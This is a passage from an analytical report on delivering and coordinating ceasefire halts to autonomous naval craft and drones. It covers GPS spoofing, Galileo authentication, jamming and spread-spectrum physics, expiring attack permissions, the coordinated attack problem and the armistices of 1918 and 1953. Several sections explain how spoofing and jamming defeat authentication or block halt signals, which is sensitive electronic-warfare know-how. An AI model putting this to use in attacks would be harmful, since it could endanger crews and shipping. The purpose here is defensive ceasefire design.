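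The blockade made these false signals a serious matter. By 11 November US forces had turned back nearly 150 merchant ships and disabled five, according to JMIC. In early December they fired on a gas carrier that was trying to get through (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Forces Disable Iran-Linked Tanker in Gulf of Oman*, 2026). An invented tanker can't be shot at, but false signals using a real ship's identity could draw fire.

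### The Baltic and the Black Sea

On 26 January 2026, fourteen European states published *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026), an open letter to the shipping industry that blames Russia for disrupting satellite navigation in the Baltic. Infomarine's *European Nations Warn Shadow Fleet Shipowners to Play By the Rules* mentions strong technical evidence that a cluster of powerful transmitters is causing the interference in the eastern Baltic. The states want a ground-based radio navigation system as a backup. Pole Star Global's *14 European States Warn of Russian GPS Interference Threatening Baltic Shipping* adds that satellite signals also set the time for ships' emergency radio, so the interference harms more than navigation.

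Two further waves of GPS jamming came in November 2026. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio and land from another direction. The affected aircraft revealed where the jamming was, but its source is less clear. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship with its AIS switched off, and both could be right.

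Lloyd's List still described the Black Sea as a hotspot in March 2026, with Russia trying to disrupt Ukrainian operations. In the better-documented case there, Global Fishing Watch again compared AIS with satellite images and found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast false data about their own positions between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports. Red could do this with its own boats during a halt, so a position report from the other side needs checking even when its signature is valid.

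### What Galileo's authentication can and cannot do

Galileo is the first of these systems to authenticate its open civilian signal for everyone. The free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational in July 2025, but a ship benefits only if its receiver can use it. The older civilian GPS signal has no such authentication.

OSNMA gets round the problem that anyone who can check a shared-key tag can also forge one. It works in this order:

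1. The satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data with a short tag, normally 40 bits, calculated from the data and a key that is still secret.
2. The receiver stores both. It cannot check the tag yet, and nobody else can forge one.
3. About 30 seconds later the satellite discloses the key.
4. The receiver confirms that the key belongs to Galileo's hash chain, whose end point carries a digital signature, and recalculates the tag. If the tags match, the data are genuine.

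By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it. This works only if the receiver's own clock is accurate to within about half a minute. Otherwise a forger could wait for the key, make a false message and pass it off as one sent earlier.

The authentication tag protects the contents of the message, but a receiver calculates its position from the time the signal arrives. An attacker can pick up the genuine signals and rebroadcast them at higher power, with a different delay for each satellite. The messages are unaltered, so their tags still pass the check. A delay of ten microseconds adds three kilometres to a measured distance, yet it is far shorter than the 30 seconds that the key disclosure allows. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge, but an attacker can rebroadcast them without decrypting them.

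Authentication does limit how far an attacker can shift a receiver's clock. With unauthenticated GPS, the attacker could set it to any time. A rebroadcast signal can only arrive late, so it can set the clock back but not forward, and only by as much as the receiver's check against its own clock allows. An attacker limited to genuine Galileo signals could therefore make a halt last up to half a minute too long, but could not end it early.

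### False positions, clocks and tracks during a halt

Suppose Blue and Red have ordered a 30-minute halt between two lines of longitude. A Blue boat is three kilometres inside the eastern line, but a false satellite-navigation signal places it one kilometre outside. The boat's software verifies that the halt is genuine but does not apply it, because the boat appears to be outside the area. Under the rules, a craft that cannot determine its position should act as if it were inside, but this does not help because the software has a position. Jamming would have done less harm, since the boat would have lost its fix and held its fire.

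A halt signal can also stop craft that nobody meant to stop, for example if someone relays it to another sea and spoofs satellite-navigation signals there. False positions could also lead drones off their agreed routes home and towards the other side's ships. Faragher recalls repeated accusations that Iran has used false signals to draw ships into its waters and seize them.

A false clock is as serious. If a craft's clock reads 14:31 at 14:05, it will treat a halt that runs until 14:30 as already over. This would not restart the attack under the safer rule, which has craft hold fire until their own commanders release them. But the craft would also reject a fresh one-time code, because the code would be for the wrong time slot. If its clock were set back to Monday, it would accept Monday's halt again.

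Part of the remedy is to state the halt as a duration. A craft can count 30 minutes from receipt on an ordinary quartz timer, which needs no satellites and would be off by less than a tenth of a second. Craft that received the message later would end their halt later, but this matters less if no craft resumes automatically.

Without any access to the weapons, a third party that wanted the fighting to continue could publish a false track of a Red boat crossing into the zone and heading at full speed for a Blue ship's last known position. If Red's boats were keeping radio silence, no genuine track would contradict it.

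### Cross-checks on board

Analysts on shore exposed most of the false tracks with satellite images, ship registers or a webcam. They took hours to expose the Khat Shekan track and months to expose the warship tracks of 2021. A craft in the strait has only seconds to check a track, so it has to rely on what it has on board.

| Cross-check | Sign of a false signal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning | The satellite position moves but the craft does not | Their own error grows, so they miss a slow shift |
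| Compass and speed sensor | The track does not match the heading or speed | Wind and currents also push a craft sideways |
| Radar or camera, compared with a chart | The coastline is in the wrong place | Land must be in range, and radar reveals the craft |
| Several antennas | All the signals come from one direction, not from across the sky | Too bulky for small munitions |
| Internal clock | Satellite time suddenly jumps | It misses very gradual changes |

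A second satellite system is a weaker check than it seems, because GPS and Galileo share a frequency and one attacker can imitate both. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes also fixing positions with signals from communications satellites and phone masts, which would be a more independent check. Radar and cameras can also test a suspicious AIS track by showing whether there is a boat at the reported position.

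These checks limit how far an attacker can shift a craft's apparent position. A boat with a top speed of 40 knots covers 1.6 kilometres in 80 seconds, so if the false signals began with the first shot, software that rejects anything faster would limit the shift to about that distance. If they began hours earlier, the shift could be larger. Inertial sensors of the kind airliners carry drift by roughly a nautical mile an hour, or 7.4 kilometres over a four-hour spell of interference like those in the Gulf. Blue and Red could allow for this drift by having each boat obey the halt unless its position is at least 7.5 kilometres outside the zone.

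Loitering munitions carry much cheaper sensors, which can drift that far in minutes. It may be better to drop the boundary for these munitions and have them obey every genuine halt signal they receive, as long as each sea has its own codes.

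## Reaching forces whose radio links are jammed

A craft can obey a halt only if it receives the signal. In the strait, Red switched on its jammers at the first shot, and some of them are close to Blue's craft. A nearby jammer can drown out a much more powerful transmitter further away.

### How a weak jammer beats a strong sender

Radio power thins out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter as much. Whether a message gets through depends on how much jamming arrives for each unit of signal:

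jamming-to-signal ratio = (Pj/Ps) × (ds/dj)²

Pj and Ps are the transmit powers of the jammer and the sender, and dj and ds are their distances from the receiver. Suppose Blue broadcasts a halt at 100 watts to a drone 50 kilometres away, and Red has a 10-watt jammer 5 kilometres from the drone. The jammer has a tenth of the power but is ten times closer, which multiplies its strength at the drone by 100. The ratio is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the jamming arrives ten times stronger than the halt.

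This assumes similar antennas. The formula in the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* teaching slides also multiplies each power by the antenna's gain, the factor by which it concentrates power in one direction. In one example, a radio-guided missile can still follow its controller when the signal is only 6% as strong as the jamming. Simpler receivers need a signal about as strong as the jamming, which the examples below assume. Blue's sender would then have to come within 16 kilometres of the drone to "burn through", or match the jammer.

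Boats are harder to reach than aircraft. With low antennas, the reflection off the surface partly cancels the direct signal, and power falls with the fourth power of distance, according to the formula in JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022). If all the antennas were at the same height, the jammer's signal in the example would be 1,000 times stronger than the halt signal. Small movements also matter. In JED's own example, a radio must be within 2.5 kilometres of its partner to match a jammer 4 kilometres away, and within 1.9 kilometres if the jammer moves a kilometre closer.

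Raising the sender's antenna helps a great deal, because received power rises with the square of the antenna's height. If Blue put its sender on a drone at 200 metres and Red's jammer stayed at 4 metres, the jamming-to-signal ratio would drop from 1,000 to 0.4. The drone would also have line of sight to a boat 50 kilometres away, which the horizon would otherwise hide. But Red can reduce this advantage by flying its jammer too.

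### Spreading the signal over a secret pattern

Another defence is to send each bit of the message as 1,000 short pulses, called chips, instead of one longer pulse. The sender flips some of the chips according to a pattern that looks random, and the receiver flips the same ones back and adds up all 1,000. The signal's chips now agree, so they add up to 1,000. Noise of the same strength doesn't follow the pattern, so most of it cancels and the rest adds up to about 32, the square root of 1,000. Power depends on the squares of these sums, which are about a million for the signal and a thousand for the noise, so the signal becomes 1,000 times stronger relative to the noise.

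For the drone, the ratio falls from 10 to 0.01, so the halt signal is now 100 times stronger than the jamming. To match it, Red would need a 1,000-watt jammer or have to bring the 10-watt one within 500 metres of the drone. Pöpper, Strasser and Čapkun, in *Jamming-resistant Broadcast Communication without Shared Keys*, put the typical gain of such systems between 100 and one million. A higher gain needs more bandwidth. At 100 bits a second, a gain of 1,000 takes up roughly 100 kilohertz, less than an FM radio station, but a gain of one million would take up about five times the whole FM band.

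In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver jump between channels together, following a secret sequence. SINCGARS, an American military radio, hops 111 times a second. A jammer can put all its power on one channel, which the radio soon leaves, or spread it thinly across many. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* explains that covering ten times the bandwidth leaves about a tenth of the power in the channel the radio is using.

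Both methods depend on keeping the pattern secret from the jammer. If Red knows the pattern, it can send noise in the same pattern. The noise then adds up just as the signal does, and the ratio returns to ten.

A halt signal that both fleets receive directly can't rely on a secret pattern to resist jamming. All 400 craft would need the pattern, so both navies would know it, as would anyone who captured a boat and took it apart. Red could use it to jam the signal around its own craft, which would keep fighting while Blue's stopped. A third state that wanted the fight to continue could jam the signal for both fleets. Digitally signing the halt message would not prevent jamming.

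Newer techniques still require a secret. *Universal MIMO Jammer Mitigation* (2024) describes a method for mobile networks in which every phone must hold a secret that the jammer does not have, and calls this requirement a substantial drawback. In a variant, each phone shares a different secret with the base station, but the station must then treat the other phones' signals as extra jamming.

A relayed halt largely avoids the problem. Red's request can reach Blue's command post by cable, and Blue can then order its own craft to stop by transmitting a pattern that Red has never seen. A joint halt can work the same way if each government broadcasts the finished text to its own craft. A neutral body could hold two patterns, one from each navy, and transmit the halt in both. Only a direct halt needs a pattern that the two enemies share, which is another reason to prefer the alternatives.

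### Spreading without a shared secret

Between 2008 and 2010, Mario Strasser, Christina Pöpper, Srdjan Čapkun and colleagues worked on ways to resist jamming when the sender and receivers share no secret. The problem they started with was circular, because two radios need a shared secret to hop frequencies together, but they need a link that resists jamming to agree on that secret.

Their first solution was uncoordinated frequency hopping. The sender and receiver each jump at random between the same publicly known channels, and a piece of the message gets through whenever they land on the same one. Even a jammer who knows the whole scheme can't predict which channel they will share.

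Hopping without a shared secret sequence slows the message down. Suppose there are 100 channels and the sender hops 111 times a second. The jammer that was ten times too strong on one channel can match the signal on ten channels at once. On each hop, the chance that both radios are on the same unjammed channel is 1% × 90%, or 0.9%, so a receiver catches one piece a second on average. If the halt message is split into four pieces sent in random order, collecting them all takes 8.3 seconds on average. Radios that shared a secret sequence would need less than a tenth of a second.

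A 32-byte one-time code could fit into a single piece. If each craft had the same chance of receiving it on every hop, fewer than one of the 400 craft, on average, would still be waiting for it after six seconds. But each hop lasts only nine milliseconds, so the link would have to run at nearly 300 times the 100 bits a second assumed for a badly jammed link.

Pöpper and colleagues then applied the idea to spreading, with government emergency alerts as their main example. An alert has to reach a large, unknown public, and some of the people receiving it might want to block it for others. A halt signal has the same difficulty with Red's navy. Their scheme, Uncoordinated DSSS, works as follows:

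1. The sender signs the message and adds an error-correcting code, which can repair up to about 13% of the bits.
2. It picks a spreading pattern at random from a public set, transmits the message and repeats it with a newly chosen pattern each time.
3. The receiver records at least two message lengths of radio, so that the recording is sure to contain one complete copy.
4. It tries the public patterns on the recording until one produces a message with a valid signature.

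The receiver can keep searching for the pattern after the transmission ends, but a jammer has to find it while the message is still on the air. The jammer could instead amplify and rebroadcast the signal without knowing the pattern, but a copy that arrives more than about one chip late no longer lines up with the original. At 100,000 chips a second, this can work only if the path through the jammer is less than about three kilometres longer than the direct path.

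The researchers' prototype received a typical message in well under 20 seconds with a spreading factor of about 126. They calculated that ten receivers would all get a message in under 30 seconds under heavy jamming. They also expected purpose-built receivers to be much faster, and processors have improved a lot since the work appeared in 2009. But if 128 craft in the strait are already fighting, 20 seconds is long enough for the fighting to spread to all 400, and a message would probably take longer to reach all 400 than to reach ten.

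*Zero-Communication Seed Establishment for Anti-Jamming Techniques* (Pecina, Mohammadi and Pöpper, 2017) also describes the uncoordinated methods as low-throughput, with significant delays under jamming. *RIS-Jamming* (2023) makes a similar criticism of uncoordinated hopping as a way to set up secret keys. It also describes an attack on another way of making keys. The attacker uses an electronically controlled reflecting panel to disturb the radio channel, whatever frequency the two ends hop to.

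Wiese and Papadimitratos (2015), in *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels*, found a theoretical limit to hopping without a shared secret. If a jammer can make each individual channel useless for reliable communication, hopping between the channels does not help. Hopping can increase how much a link carries when at least one channel still works. Blue and Red should therefore probably keep the uncoordinated methods as a backup for craft that their own secret links have failed to reach.

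### Repeating the message

The simplest remedy is to keep sending the halt. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of reaching each Blue craft. One attempt would then miss 70% of the 200 craft, or 140. If the attempts are independent, ten would miss 2.8% (0.7^10), or about six craft. After twenty, the expected number missed is about 0.2, so the halt would usually reach the whole fleet. At 2.6 seconds per one-time code, ten attempts take 26 seconds and twenty take 51.

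Jamming breaks the assumption that attempts are independent, because the jammer is usually still there for the next attempt. In the worst case, 60 of Blue's craft are clear of jamming and receive every broadcast, while the other 140 are close to a jammer and receive none. The average chance is still 30% per attempt, but a thousand attempts would miss the same 140 craft. In a milder case, half the fleet has a 50% chance per attempt and the other half has 10%. The average is still 30%, but on average ten attempts would miss about 35 craft and twenty would miss about 12.

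The attempts therefore have to differ. Blue could change frequency, transmit from several places, use a satellite or vary the timing so that jamming cannot be timed to the next broadcast. It could also let craft that have received the halt repeat it to their neighbours. A boat with a 10-watt radio two kilometres away can be heard over a 10-watt jammer five kilometres away, because the jamming-to-signal ratio is only 0.16 even without spread-spectrum transmission. The fourth-power rule for low antennas makes it lower still. A repeated halt carries its own proof of authenticity, so the receiving craft need not trust the boat that passes it on. However, a boat reveals its position when it transmits.

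Switching off the jammers would help more than any of this. The agreed halt could require each side to switch off its jammers first, and orders to a few jammers are quicker to deliver than orders to 200 craft. This requirement would not stop jamming by an outsider or by an officer who wanted to keep fighting.

According to JED, jamming can also block a link in only one direction. A drone may then receive the halt order and stop but be unable to confirm that it has, so its commander keeps repeating the order.

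### What jamming did to weapons in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how armed forces respond to jamming. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes how forces constantly changed their radios. In 2023, small attack drones mostly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, they used frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, many had digital links that hopped between frequencies, and neither side's jammers could cover the whole range along the front.

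Drone makers could not change a halt signal's frequencies as quickly as they can change a drone's main radio, because two enemies would have to agree on those frequencies in advance and build them into every craft. That would give a jammer years to prepare. Drones whose makers kept changing the main radio would also need a separate receiver for the halt signal.

Other changes would make a halt easier to deliver. Molloy reports that drones now hover at altitude to relay messages, and that a growing number carry Ukrainian SIM cards so operators can steer them over the mobile phone network. Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones at scale around January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. A satellite signal arrives from above, so a jammer on a boat has trouble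 drowning it out if the receiving antenna mostly ignores signals from the side. A halt sent by satellite would depend on a company that could cut off either fleet.

Armed forces have also responded to jamming by building weapons that do not need a radio link. *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), a briefing by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, described lethal autonomous weapons as one such response. In October UNIDIR published a fuller study, *Electronic Warfare and Innovations in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which covers the implications for arms control. Jamming thus makes an order to halt harder to deliver and gives militaries a reason to build the weapons for which such an order is most necessary.

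### Weapons that a broadcast may not reach

Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a hair-thin fibre-optic cable back to the operator. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, first documented Russian ones on 7 March 2024. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gave their typical range in January as 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy reports later cases of 40 to 50 kilometres and Russian efforts to reach 65. The drones are also spreading to other wars, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) describes Hezbollah adopting them.

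A drone controlled through a cable may have no radio receiver, so it would not receive a broadcast order to halt. But because a person is flying it, it is not strictly an autonomous weapon, and that person can break off the attack as long as the cable holds. Getting the order to the operator can be difficult, since they may be hiding somewhere with poor communications. If the cable snaps, a drone with software that can guide it through the last part of an attack might carry on.

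Some crews land these drones near a road to wait for a target. Molloy's interviewees call them "sleeping" or "ambush" drones. If a crew abandoned one after a ceasefire, it would probably be harmless without its operator, but an autonomous version would remain dangerous, like a mine that could fly.

Even very low frequency radio reaches submerged craft only down to a few tens of metres at most, and it needs huge antennas on shore, which are easy to find and bomb. Sound travels much further underwater, but at about 1,500 metres a second it takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, and an enemy can jam it with noise. The 15 underwater patrol craft on each side of the strait raise an aerial every half hour, so repeating a halt signal for 30 minutes gives each of them one chance to receive it.

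A navy may switch off a craft's receiver, perhaps to save power during weeks of waiting, to keep hackers out, or because it no longer trusts halt messages. As a compromise, the craft could listen at regular times. If the sender repeats a 2.6-second code without a break, the craft has to listen for just over five seconds to be sure of catching one complete copy. Listening once a minute would leave the receiver off more than 90% of the time, but a minute is long enough for a fight to grow from two craft to 128. If the receiver is off permanently, only something already on board can stop the craft.

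### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission is authority to attack that lapses unless someone renews it. Many civilian drones behave in a similar way, flying home when they lose their controller's signal. For Blue's craft it could work like this:

1. Before launch, Blue gives each craft permission to attack for a fixed time, which the craft counts on its own timer.
2. While Blue wants the craft to be able to fight, it keeps broadcasting renewal codes, each valid only for a short time slot.
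3. A craft that receives a valid code restarts its timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the craft holds fire until Blue gives it a new permission.

To halt its fleet, Blue stops sending renewals. This works even on craft that can't receive signals, so jamming can't block it. Red can do the same with its own craft, so the two governments need only agree, perhaps by telephone, to let their permissions lapse. Each navy can send its renewals in its own secret spreading pattern because enemy craft don't need to decode them.

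Choosing how long a permission should last is hard. In the table below, the sender transmits a renewal every 2.6 seconds, and each one has an independent 30% chance of reaching a craft. Both governments stop renewing 20 seconds after the first shot, when eight craft are fighting. The last column shows how many craft would be fighting when the last permission runs out if that number kept doubling every ten seconds.

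| Length of permission | Chances to renew | Craft out of 200 that miss every renewal | Craft fighting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 69 | 16 |
| 30 seconds | 11 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 minute | 23 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 234 | 0 | 400 |

A ten-second permission would keep the fight small, but a third of Blue's fleet would repeatedly lose its authority by accident. A one-minute permission almost never lapses by accident under these assumptions, but it lasts too long to contain the fight. Thirty seconds is a possible compromise, though it would still let the fight grow eightfold.

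These figures also assume that nobody is trying to block the renewals. Ordinary autonomous weapons may keep fighting when jammed, but weapons with expiring permissions stop when their permissions run out. If Blue used 30-second permissions, Red could disarm Blue's uncrewed force by jamming it for 30 seconds, without stealing a key or forging a message, and then attack with crewed warships.

Secret spreading makes this attack harder. With a spreading factor of 1,000, Red would have to bring its 10-watt jammers within about 500 metres of Blue's craft, as in the earlier example, and would need a great many of them. But Red could learn the pattern from one captured craft if the whole fleet shared it. Blue could also let craft without permission keep shooting down incoming munitions, which would protect some of its boats but not win a battle.

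Most navies would probably accept only permissions that last hours, which is far too long to stop a flash war. These permissions would still stop a drone that missed the ceasefire signal the same day, instead of leaving it to fight until its battery or ammunition ran out. The operating-time limits in the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons would have a similar effect, as would the non-renewable 24-hour timers on the seabed mines in the strait.

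The right length for a permission also differs between weapons. A loitering munition with an hour's battery could have permission for a single flight and need no renewal. An underwater patrol craft that listens every half hour would have 12 chances to receive a renewal during a six-hour permission. If each chance had a 30% probability of success, the craft would miss all 12 about once in 70 times. It could also keep attacking for up to six hours after both governments stopped sending renewals.

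## Getting both sides to stop at the same moment

Suppose all 400 craft are fighting when the halt arrives, and Blue's craft stop a minute before Red's. If each craft disables one opponent every five minutes on average (an invented rate), Red's 200 would disable 40 of Blue's in that minute and lose none. Each navy therefore wants to be sure that the other is stopping before stopping its own craft. No exchange of messages can make both navies sure if the radio link between them can lose messages.

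### Why acknowledgements never settle it

Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) traces it to a 1975 paper on computer networks and to Jim Gray, who formalised it in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on hills overlooking an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the message reaches General B. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

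Blue and Red have the same problem with stopping instead of attacking. The proof that they cannot solve it takes five steps:

1. Suppose the navies have a procedure that always makes both do the same thing, and that both keep fighting if no message arrives.
2. Of all the exchanges that end with both stopping, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. At least one must arrive, and we can say that Blue sent the last one.
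3. Now suppose that this last message, and anything sent after it, had failed to arrive. Blue has received exactly what it received before, so it still stops.
4. Since the procedure always makes both do the same thing, Red must stop as well, even without the message.
5. Both have now stopped after an exchange in which fewer messages arrived, which contradicts step 2. So no such procedure exists.

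Stronger transmitters and digital signatures can't guarantee that both sides stop at the same moment as long as any message might fail to arrive. Allowing one side to stop later doesn't solve the problem either. Halpern and Moses studied two generals who coordinate an attack through messages that may be lost, and proved that no procedure can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

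No finite exchange of messages can guarantee that Red and Blue stop at the same moment. After one message arrives, Red knows that Blue wants to stop. After the reply arrives, Blue knows that Red knows. Each delivery adds at most one such layer of knowledge, but a guaranteed simultaneous stop requires all of the infinitely many layers, a condition called common knowledge.

### Accepting a small risk

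Both sides can still have a high probability of stopping together, though the proof rules out certainty. Red could announce that it will stop at a given moment whatever happens, and repeat the announcement until then. Blue stops at that moment if it has received at least one copy. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of arriving, the chance that Red stops alone after sending ten copies is about one in a thousand. Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum proved in *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* that two parties cannot do better than this in the same number of rounds when at least half of all messages arrive.

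On worse links, they found that the two sides agree more often if each switches to the other's position whenever it hears it. Agreement then comes as soon as exactly one message gets through in a round. At the 30% delivery rate assumed earlier for jammed craft, ten rounds leave a 0.4% chance of disagreement, compared with 2.8% for simple repetition. But the rule is no use for a halt, because in half the cases where the sides agree, the one that wanted to stop has switched and both go on fighting.

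A jammer that can choose which messages to block could also let the exchange run until one more message would make Red stop, then block that one. Varghese and Lynch (1996) countered this by keeping the stopping threshold secret. In a 100-round version, one side picks a random number from 1 to 100 and includes it in its encrypted messages. Each side counts the layers of acknowledgement it has received and stops only if its count reaches the secret number by the end. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the sides disagree only if the counts differ and the secret number equals the higher one. A jammer that can't read the number has at most a one in 100 chance of causing this.

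Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no procedure with R rounds can improve on this risk of one in R. Even with messages as short as a one-time code, 100 rounds over the slow link take more than four minutes. Ten rounds take 26 seconds but leave a 10% risk.

The method also assumes that the pattern of lost messages is independent of the random number, as Aspnes explains in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020). That is reasonable if the jammer is an outsider. But if Red both picks the number and runs the jammers, it knows exactly when to cut the link so that Blue stops alone.

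### A fixed time on every clock

A shared clock can replace the acknowledgements. As Halpern and Moses point out, if everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without anyone sending a message. If Blue and Red had agreed in peacetime that all their craft would hold fire for a minute at noon, jamming could not prevent the pause.

A halt ordered during a fight still has to reach the craft, but it can set a stopping time in the near future, so that a craft that receives the first broadcast and one that receives the tenth stop together. A signed message can state the time directly. One-time codes can also convey it if the two sides assign each code to a time in advance. Storing a hash for every ten seconds of a year would take about 100 megabytes.

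The clocks do not have to be very good. An error of one part per million is 3.6 milliseconds an hour, in which time a subsonic missile travels about a metre. The error grows with the time since someone last set the clock:

| Clock error | After an hour | After a day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part per million | 0.0036 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 20 parts per million | 0.07 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 52 seconds |

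If two clocks drift equally in opposite directions, the gap between them is twice the error of either one. This hardly matters for a patrol drone whose crew set its clock that morning. But an underwater craft's clock could be off by most of a minute after a month at sea, and if the craft corrects it by satellite, it may pick up a false time signal.

Deciding how far ahead to set the halt is harder. The governments might choose a moment 30 seconds after the first broadcast, which leaves time for ten broadcasts. If the broadcasts begin 20 seconds into the fight, when eight craft are fighting, 64 will be fighting by the halt. The governments could slow the spread by forbidding craft that have received the signal but are not yet fighting from joining in. Under this rule, craft already under attack would not have to stop early.

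At the 30% delivery rate, about six Blue craft would miss all ten broadcasts. They should stop as soon as they hear a later one, and Red should not treat any shots they fire before then as a breach. Ten more broadcasts would reach nearly all of them, so a 30-second grace period would be enough unless a jammer kept blocking the same craft.

The 100 seconds allowed for missiles in flight should cover only hits from missiles launched before the halt. If they also covered new shots, a side could keep attacking for longer than the fighting takes to spread to all 400 craft. A side could cheat even within the 30-second period, but comparing the number of craft still firing with the number expected to be late gives some protection. If 100 Red craft are still firing ten seconds after the halt, ordinary message loss is not a plausible explanation.

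### The last hours in 1918 and 1953

German delegates signed the armistice that ended the First World War at 5:10 a.m. on 11 November 1918, and it took effect at 11 a.m. Joseph Persico's article on HistoryNet puts that day's losses at nearly 11,000 dead, wounded and missing. The Germans lost about 4,120, the Americans more than 3,500, the British Empire about 2,400 and the French an estimated 1,170. Bunk's *A Hundred Years After the Armistice* gives the total as 2,738 killed and 8,206 wounded or missing.

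These figures cover the whole day, because the armies did not count casualties by the hour. The Bunk essay argues that the vast majority came after the signing, since it was dark at 5 a.m. and troops almost always attacked in daylight. But American marines were crossing the Meuse under fire at about 4 a.m., in an operation that caused more than 1,100 casualties, so the share before the signing may be larger than the essay suggests. In any case, the approaching halt did not reduce the killing. According to Persico, an average of 2,250 soldiers had been dying each day on the Western Front, and more than that died on the last day even though fighting stopped at 11 a.m.

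Some delay was necessary, since a runner reached one American brigade with the news only at 10:44. But General John Pershing, the American commander, gave officers no instructions in his order for the time before 11. General William Haan refused a subordinate's request to attack merely to straighten the line, and the only losses in Haan's division came from artillery fire. General William Wright sent troops to take the town of Stenay, partly for its bathing facilities, and his division suffered 365 casualties. In PBS's *Bloody Resolution to WWI Remembered on Veterans Day*, Persico says that the Allied commander, Marshal Foch, wanted to punish the Germans until the last minute.

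Pershing later told Congress that nobody had known whether the Germans were sincere or were using the armistice talks to gain time. Blue and Red would have the same reason not to stop first. That reason is less convincing for the hours after the signing, and Pershing's chief of operations conceded that an order to stop as soon as possible would not have endangered American forces. But the Germans were beaten and retreating. Easing off early would be more dangerous for either of two equal fleets, so the time between agreeing to a ceasefire and starting it has to be short.

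In Korea, the two sides finished signing the armistice at 10:12 a.m. on 27 July 1953. The text, reproduced in USFK's *Armistice Agreement*, required all ground, naval and air forces to cease hostilities twelve hours after it was signed. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that artillery and mortar fire, air attacks and naval shelling continued until the fighting stopped at 10 p.m.

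According to Korean War Online's *Finale*, a chapter from a US Army history, the Chinese and North Korean negotiators proposed waiting seven and a half days before the ceasefire because the neutral inspectors might need at least a week to arrive and start work. The United Nations Command wanted twelve hours, and the other side accepted that, so the fighting stopped before anyone was ready to check compliance. Because the UN Command knew when the halt would come and that inspections would start later, it had a reason to attack harder beforehand. Its aircraft spent the last hours bombing airfields, railways and roads to limit what the other side could do before inspections began.

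### Halting in stages

Blue and Red could stop a few craft at a time to limit what either would lose if the other cheated. In each round, each side stands down 20 of its 200 craft and checks that the other has done the same before the next round begins. If Red cheats in the first round, Blue has 180 active craft against Red's 200, whereas the same cheating in a single-step halt would leave Blue with none. Neither side can be certain in any round that the other will stop, but cheating gains an advantage of at most 20 craft in that round.

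Those 20 craft matter more as the active fleets shrink. A side that cheats in the fifth round has 120 active craft against 100, in the ninth 40 against 20, and in the tenth 20 against none. If each side instead stood down a tenth of its remaining craft each round, a cheating side would have at most ten active craft for every nine on the other side. But it would take 22 rounds to get below 20 craft, and the final step to zero would still carry the full risk. Blue can reduce that risk if its stood-down craft stay armed and their commanders can release them quickly.

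The limit of 20 craft also depends on accurate checks. If Red secretly kept two craft active in each round and Blue never noticed, Red would have 20 active craft at the end and Blue none.

The time needed for these checks largely determines how long the halt takes:

| Time to check each round | Ten rounds of 20 craft | Four rounds of 50 | Two rounds of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
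| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Fewer, larger rounds save time, but a side that cheats gains more in each one. The underwater patrol craft would need a separate schedule because they raise an aerial only once every half hour, which makes half an hour per check realistic for them.

Standing down in stages is too slow to stop a flash war, because craft that have not yet stood down keep fighting during the checks. With 30-second checks, even two rounds take a minute, long enough for the number of craft fighting to grow 64-fold if nothing else slows it. It would be better for every craft to hold fire at one fixed moment, while staying armed, and for the two sides then to withdraw in stages. To fit ten rounds of withdrawal into a 30-minute halt, each check would have to take under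 three minutes.

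## How sensors and drones watched ceasefires in Sinai and Donbas

Withdrawing in stages works only if each side can quickly check whether the other has complied and believes the result. From 1976 to 1980, a small American mission in the Sinai desert made this possible for Egypt and Israel, using ground sensors and binoculars. From 2014 to 2022, a much larger international mission used drones and cameras to watch the front line in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. It recorded well over a million ceasefire violations but could not stop them. Both examples involve weapons controlled by people, because there has been no ceasefire between autonomous forces to study.

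### What Egypt and Israel asked for

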